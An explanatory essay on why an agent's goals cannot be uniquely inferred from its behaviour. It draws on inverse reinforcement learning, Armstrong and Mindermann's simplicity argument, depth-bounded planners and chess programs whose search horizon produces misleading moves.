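An opponent sees only the moves a chess program makes, while its programmer can also read the code. The moves are compatible with almost any goal. The code rules out far more goals, but two people who have read all of it can still disagree about what the program's goal is.

### Many goals for the same moves

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that observed behaviour is optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. One solution is a reward of zero everywhere, because all behaviour is then equally good. Mario Martin uses this solution in university lecture slides to show that the problem is ill-posed. Researchers exclude it with rules of thumb, such as choosing the reward that gives the observed action the widest margin over the second-best one.

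A formula describes all the other solutions. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it from earlier work by Metelli and others. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $s'$, the behaviour is optimal exactly when the reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and the penalty $\zeta$ is zero for the observed action and zero or more for any other. Along any line, the $V$ terms cancel in pairs, as the leaf scores did when Sorg and colleagues turned them into rewards. Every line is therefore worth $V(s_0)$ minus its penalties, and the observed behaviour has no penalties. Setting both $V$ and $\zeta$ to zero gives the reward of zero, while setting only $V$ to zero gives a reward that penalises moves the agent didn't make.

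The formula works for any discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so we can't tell from behaviour alone how much weight an agent gives to the future. The room controllers, for example, made the same corrections whether they planned two steps ahead or gave the temperature half as much weight.

Experiments can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the robot that can collect a prize worth 1 one step to its left or a prize worth 10 six steps to its right goes left. It may look too few steps ahead, discount heavily, or simply prefer the small prize. We then move the large prize closer, and the robot goes right when that prize is two steps away but left when it is three steps away. This rules out a simple preference for the small prize. The robot could still be a planner that looks two steps ahead, or a planner with no depth limit and a discount factor between about 0.1 and 0.32. Putting a prize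 worth 1,000 three steps to the right would distinguish the two, because only the discounting planner would go right.

This works because we considered only three kinds of robot, knew what the prizes were worth to the robot, and could change the prizes. Someone studying recorded games has none of these advantages.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this doesn't work for goals. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, where the planner is any rule that turns a reward into a way of acting. Three explanations then fit whatever the agent does:

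- The agent looks only at the immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each action it takes and 0 for anything else.
- The agent picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each action it takes and 0 for anything else.
- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces the same actions whatever the reward is.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any correct explanation, including the true one, contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, because one can apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. None of them can therefore be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. (This depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language with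 a one-character name for the true explanation.)

A fourth explanation negates both parts of the true one. In a chess program, this means reversing the sign of every score, including the coded utility, and swapping the maxima and minima. Apart from ties, the program still plays the same moves, but its code now describes a player that rates winning as the worst result and always chooses the move with the lowest score for itself. The two versions are about equally long, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

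The mistake could lead to large losses for anyone who acts on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about an assistant that doesn't know which reward it should serve. Whatever the assistant does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any assistant could cause.

They also argue that a reasonable account of a human being must be longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record many biases in detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker for a chess program, because its planner fits into a short piece of code. The shortest description of the program's moves may well be the program itself. An observer who found that description would know the search depth and evaluation function and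 could predict every move, but would still have to decide which part to call the goal.

More data doesn't help if the planner can be anything. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) makes the same point about methods that try to learn the planner and the reward together. Even with unlimited observations, one can explain any action by adding something to the reward or a bias to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour, since they often judge each other's goals similarly.

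### Estimating how far someone looks ahead

Researchers who estimate planning limits therefore start by choosing a family of planners. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses agents that may have false beliefs and may multiply the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. This kind of discounting can make people reverse their choice between $100 and a later $110 as both rewards get closer.

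Their agents walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but passes a doughnut shop and stops there. This makes sense if she prefers the café from a distance but didn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be up close. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculated how probable each one was given the routes. In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's longer route. A model in which preferences don't change implies that the agent prefers doughnuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also chose the café.

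Both figures are close to 50%, and the margin of error for the judges was 7 percentage points. The test shows that changing the assumed family of planners can reverse a conclusion about preferences, but not that the new conclusion is right. In another test, the judges didn't know what the agent believed. They attributed Beth's detour more often to a false belief that a noodle shop was open than to her avoiding temptation.

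Evans and colleagues estimated discounting, not search depth. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Hula and others had estimated planning depth from people's choices in simple economic games. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, developed a more general method. They assume that an agent runs a known type of search for an unknown amount of time $\beta$, so the probability of an action is

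$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, \beta).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the action after a search of length $\beta$ with reward $R$. The method fits the reward and the distribution $p(\beta)$ to the observed actions. It needs little extra computation, because a search of twenty steps also produces the results for one to nineteen steps.

In the first example, an agent in a maze can reach either of two stars. It picks the orange star when both are easy to find. When the walls make a route to the orange star harder to find without making it longer, the agent goes to the blue one. Discounting can't explain the switch, because the distance hasn't changed. An unlimited planner that gets a reward only for reaching a star can't explain it either.

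Jacob and colleagues then tested the method on mazes with five exits. Their agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead but shared the same rewards and the same rule for scoring the squares where the search stopped. The method recovered the five depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new positions. A standard model, which treats poor choices as random noise around the best one, predicted 20%. The researchers suspect that the remaining errors came from misjudging the rewards of the exits, so even here the depth may have been easier to recover than the goal. The agents were also exactly the kind of planner that the method assumes.

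They had no such guarantee with human chess players. They trained one neural network on about 6 million moves to evaluate positions and suggest moves. They then used about 75,000 other moves to estimate how many positions players of different strengths examined, assuming that every player uses Monte Carlo tree search and wants to win.

| Model of human players | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
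| Network without search | 42.06% |
| Same search budget of 100 for everyone | 43.64% |
| Different exploration constant for each rating group | 43.77% |
| Different search budget for each rating group | 44.17% |

The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as expected if they measure how much people think. However, they improved predictions by only about half a percentage point over a fixed budget. The model also uses the same evaluation for all players, so if stronger players judge positions better, it can represent this only as more search. The result for time allowed is more convincing, because extra time should affect how much players search more than how well they judge positions.

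The horizon that best fits a planner's behaviour may not be the one the planner used. Xu and colleagues generated behaviour from planners with a discount factor of 0.99, then tried to learn the reward and the discount factor together, using four kinds of grid task and two standard methods. For each of 20 discount factors, they learned a reward from 80% of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. The factor that worked best was below 0.99 in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data.

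They explain this as overfitting. A learner that assumes a longer horizon has more policies to choose from, so it can fit accidents in a small set of data. In their proof, only one policy is possible when the discount factor is zero. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and Mindermann's first explanation, which reproduces any policy without looking ahead. The proof may need tighter limits on the rewards than they state. The experiments still show that the horizon that predicts best can be much shorter than the real one, even when the planner is optimal.

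### A rule that nobody wrote

Reading the code removes the uncertainty about search depth, but a goal that helps predict the program's moves may not be written anywhere in the code. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a chess program's designer criticizing a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because it told opponents they could expect to chase that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early".

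Dennett didn't explain where the habit came from, but Shannon's formula shows how it can arise. Suppose each side has opened by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares. White has 29 legal moves, and so would Black if it were Black's turn. If White's queen goes to h5, White has 39 moves available and Black has 26, a difference of +13. If White brings out a knight to f3, as most human players do, the knight blocks White's own queen and a pawn. White then has 27 moves and Black 29, a difference of −2. With Shannon's weight of 0.1 per move, the queen move scores 1.5 pawns higher. The formula has no rule about the opening or about when to move the queen, and a shallow search stops before the moves in which White loses time because Black's pieces attack the queen.

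Fodor argued that having a belief or a desire means standing in a certain relation to a sentence in a mental language. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, believing that whales are mammals means bearing the appropriate psychological relation to a mental sentence with that meaning. Another version of the entry describes the common metaphor of a "belief-box" and a "desire-box". A mental sentence is a desire because of how the system uses it.

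Dennett's example seems to be a problem for this view, because the program has no such sentence in its desire-box. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the program doesn't need one. A system must explicitly represent the things it computes with, such as the positions on the board, but it may follow a rule without representing it. The queen rule would be one of the program's thoughts if the program consulted it as a step in its operation, but in Dennett's case it doesn't. Programmers similarly distinguish knowledge that a program stores as data from knowledge built into its procedures.

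Fodor's reply keeps the link between explicit representation and thought, but he then has to accept that the designer's remark predicts the program's play without describing anything the program wants or believes. Dennett regarded useful predictions like this one as a good enough reason to attribute a belief.

The coded utility is a problem for Fodor's standard too. A reader can find the line in the program that gives a win the value 1, but the program rarely uses that line to choose a middlegame move. If a goal has to take part in the computation, the piece values qualify but the value of a win usually doesn't.

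### What is the program's goal?

The trapped bishop is a good test for any answer. White cannot save the bishop, but the three-ply search sacrifices a pawn to delay its capture beyond the search depth.

The programmer would probably say that the program's goal is to win and that the sacrifice is a mistake. In a 2020 forum post, Adam Shimi argued more generally that a system can have a goal and be bad at achieving it. He suggested comparing the system's behaviour with the behaviour that learning algorithms produce when they train for that goal with different amounts of resources. On this view, a weak chess program and a strong one can have the same goal.

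In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a more exact standard for limited machines. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better in the environments where it has to work. Even a bounded optimal program makes some bad moves, because the machine doesn't have time to check everything and avoiding them would make its play worse elsewhere, but other bad moves are avoidable because a different program for the same machine would play better overall. Berliner's three-ply program falls short of this standard if a modest change, such as checking the end of the best line, would have improved its results.

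Treating the coded utility as the goal explains why the programmer would want to repair the program. But it explains very little about the sacrifice, because the search reaches no finished games from this position. The utility therefore didn't cause this choice, though it may still be the program's goal in some sense.

The search value determined the move. Sacrificing the pawn scores about −1 and retreating the bishop scores −2 or −3, so the program sacrifices the pawn. Anyone who can run the search can predict this without assuming that the program made a mistake. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post about agents that learn from rewards, supports a similar answer. It argues that an agent that plans with a learned estimate of future reward is generally trying to do something other than maximize the reward signal. It treats desires as working parts of the agent's algorithm,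 not as a convenient way to describe behaviour. The agents in that post can't check what reward an imagined situation would bring. A chess program can check the value of any finished game its search reaches, because the rules determine it, so its search value and its utility agree at those positions.

The search value is hard to treat as the program's goal because it applies to only one turn. In the model where White has five delaying moves and a piece worth 3 under attack, a four-ply search starts with a best score of −2. If we keep counting the pawns already lost, its best scores on the next four turns are −3, −4, −5 and −7. The scores keep falling although the program chooses the highest one every turn. If its goal were a high search value over the whole game, it would be pursuing that goal badly too.

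A third answer, following Dennett's approach, is to attribute whatever goal best predicts the program's behavior. For the trapped bishop, this might be "avoid losing the bishop in the next three plies, if doing so loses less than a bishop's worth of material". An opponent can use such a description without seeing the code, as Friedel did when he stepped away from the chess computer's knight and provoked the computer into giving up pawns.

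This answer depends on what "best" means. The short description covers one kind of position and leaves out most of the program's moves. The exact effective objective reproduces every move of a simple fixed-depth program, but it is no shorter than the program. Armstrong and Mindermann's negated explanation, that the program is trying to lose and failing, predicts the moves equally well. Someone who wants to predict the program's moves therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description, and has to assume in advance that the negated explanation is false.

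### Changing only the depth

People who disagree about these answers can still agree on an experiment that varies the search depth, keeps the coded utility and the evaluation function fixed, and compares the moves. If the cutoff causes a bad move, the move should disappear once the search extends past the problem. If the programmer coded the wrong utility, deeper search should make the program better at achieving the wrong result.

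Suppose a programmer accidentally gives a draw the value 1, the same as a win. The evaluation is always below 1, and a position in which White is a rook ahead scores 0.8. White can win by playing normally or force a draw by checking the king back and forth. The checks produce the same position after plies 1, 5 and 9, and the third occurrence makes the game a draw. The table compares this program with a correct one. It also repeats the losses from the delay model, which are the same for both programs.

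| Search depth (plies) | Points lost through delays | Rook ahead, draw worth 0 | Rook ahead, draw worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Plays on | Plays on |
| 4 | 7 | Plays on | Plays on |
| 8 | 3 | Plays on | Plays on |
| 10 | 3 | Plays on | Forces the draw |

At search depths up to eight plies, nobody could tell the two programs apart by their moves in these positions. At ten plies, the faulty program finds the draw and plays into it from a winning position. The error was always in its code, but shallower searches never reached a position where it mattered. By ten plies, both programs have also stopped giving up pawns to delay the loss of a piece.

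The agents in Jacob and colleagues' maze experiment also differed only in search depth, which is partly why the method could recover the depths from their routes.

If a planner's choices improve as it searches deeper, that is good evidence that the cutoff caused the earlier mistakes. If its choices get worse, that doesn't prove the utility was coded wrongly, because lookahead pathology or overrated leaves can have the same effect. Delaying moves also don't disappear steadily as depth increases, since one delay can still hide a loss that is due on the last ply of the search.

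Some faults hardly change with search depth. A program may misjudge a fortress at both 10 and 40 plies, and it may waste moves at any depth if it gives every win the same value.

In the cleanest version of the experiment, the program searches to the end of the game, so the evaluation no longer affects the result. Any bad move must then come from the coded utility, the way the program breaks ties or a bug in the search. This is possible in noughts and crosses and in small chess endgames. In a full game of chess, one can only observe how the errors change as the search depth increases.

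The experiment sets the coded utility apart from the other two answers. The search value and the most useful description of the program's behavior both change with search depth, and with a deep enough search the program's choices approach those that maximize the coded utility. But a program that always searches four plies never reaches that depth, and anyone who plays against it or relies on it needs to know what it does at four plies.

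An observer without the code can roughly test the effect of search depth by giving the program more time, but this assumes that extra time changes only the depth. A programmer could write a program that plays for a draw when it has less than a second and for a win when it has more. Its moves would look like the effect of a deeper search, and the observer would have to read the code to see that the goal had changed.

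### What a planner can find out about itself

A chess program has better access to its own workings than any observer does, because it could print its coded utility, its search depth and every weight in its evaluation function without error. People don't have this kind of access to their own workings, and neither does an agent that has to learn its reward from experience.

None of this shows which of the program's scores are wrong. The error at a leaf is $E(s) - V^*(s)$, and the program computes only $E(s)$. Finding $V^*(s)$ requires a search to the end of the game or an outside source such as a tablebase. A program that had $V^*$ would use it to choose moves, so the error in $E$ would no longer matter.

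A program can still learn something from its own record. If its scores were exact, they would stay the same from turn to turn as long as both sides played the best moves. The four-ply planner's scores went from −2 to −3, −4, −5 and −7 even though Black played the replies that the search expected, so at least some of them were wrong. Over many games, a program could use such drops to estimate how much it overrates its position on average, as Smith and Winkler do when they adjust the estimate for a chosen project. This average doesn't identify which scores are wrong. It also misses errors that stay constant, such as KataGo's confidence of winning, which was above 99% while its opponent was surrounding its stones.

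A planner could also predict its own future choices, as Beth does on her way to lunch. In the example with five delays, the four-ply planner would run its usual search on the present position, play out the chosen move and the expected reply, and search again from there. After five searches, it would have followed its own play for ten plies and found a loss of 7 points, compared with 3 for giving up the piece immediately. This method takes far less work than searching every line to ten plies, and it exposes the repeated sacrifices that no single search counts. But it follows only one line, and the opponent may not make the predicted replies.

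Many programs can already use a simpler check. They search to one ply, then two, then three, until time runs out, so they can compare the scores from each depth with almost no extra computation. In the following table, White's piece is under attack as before, and White has five delaying moves, which either give up a pawn each or give up nothing.

| Search depth (plies) | Best score if each delay gives up a pawn | Best score if delays give up nothing |
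|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 to 11 | −3 | 0 |
| 12 or more | −3 | −3 |

The true loss is 3 points in both cases. When the delays give up pawns, the score of a planner that can search only four plies falls from 0 to −1 and then to −2. This decline suggests that a deeper search would lower the score again, although the planner can't determine where the fall will stop.

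Scores can also rise and fall between odd and even depths in a safe position, because the bias depends on which player moves last. A planner that treated every change as a warning would spend much of its time on false alarms.

If the delaying moves sacrifice nothing, the comparison doesn't reveal the error. A planner that searches eleven plies gets a score of 0 at each depth, and every one of those scores is wrong by three points.
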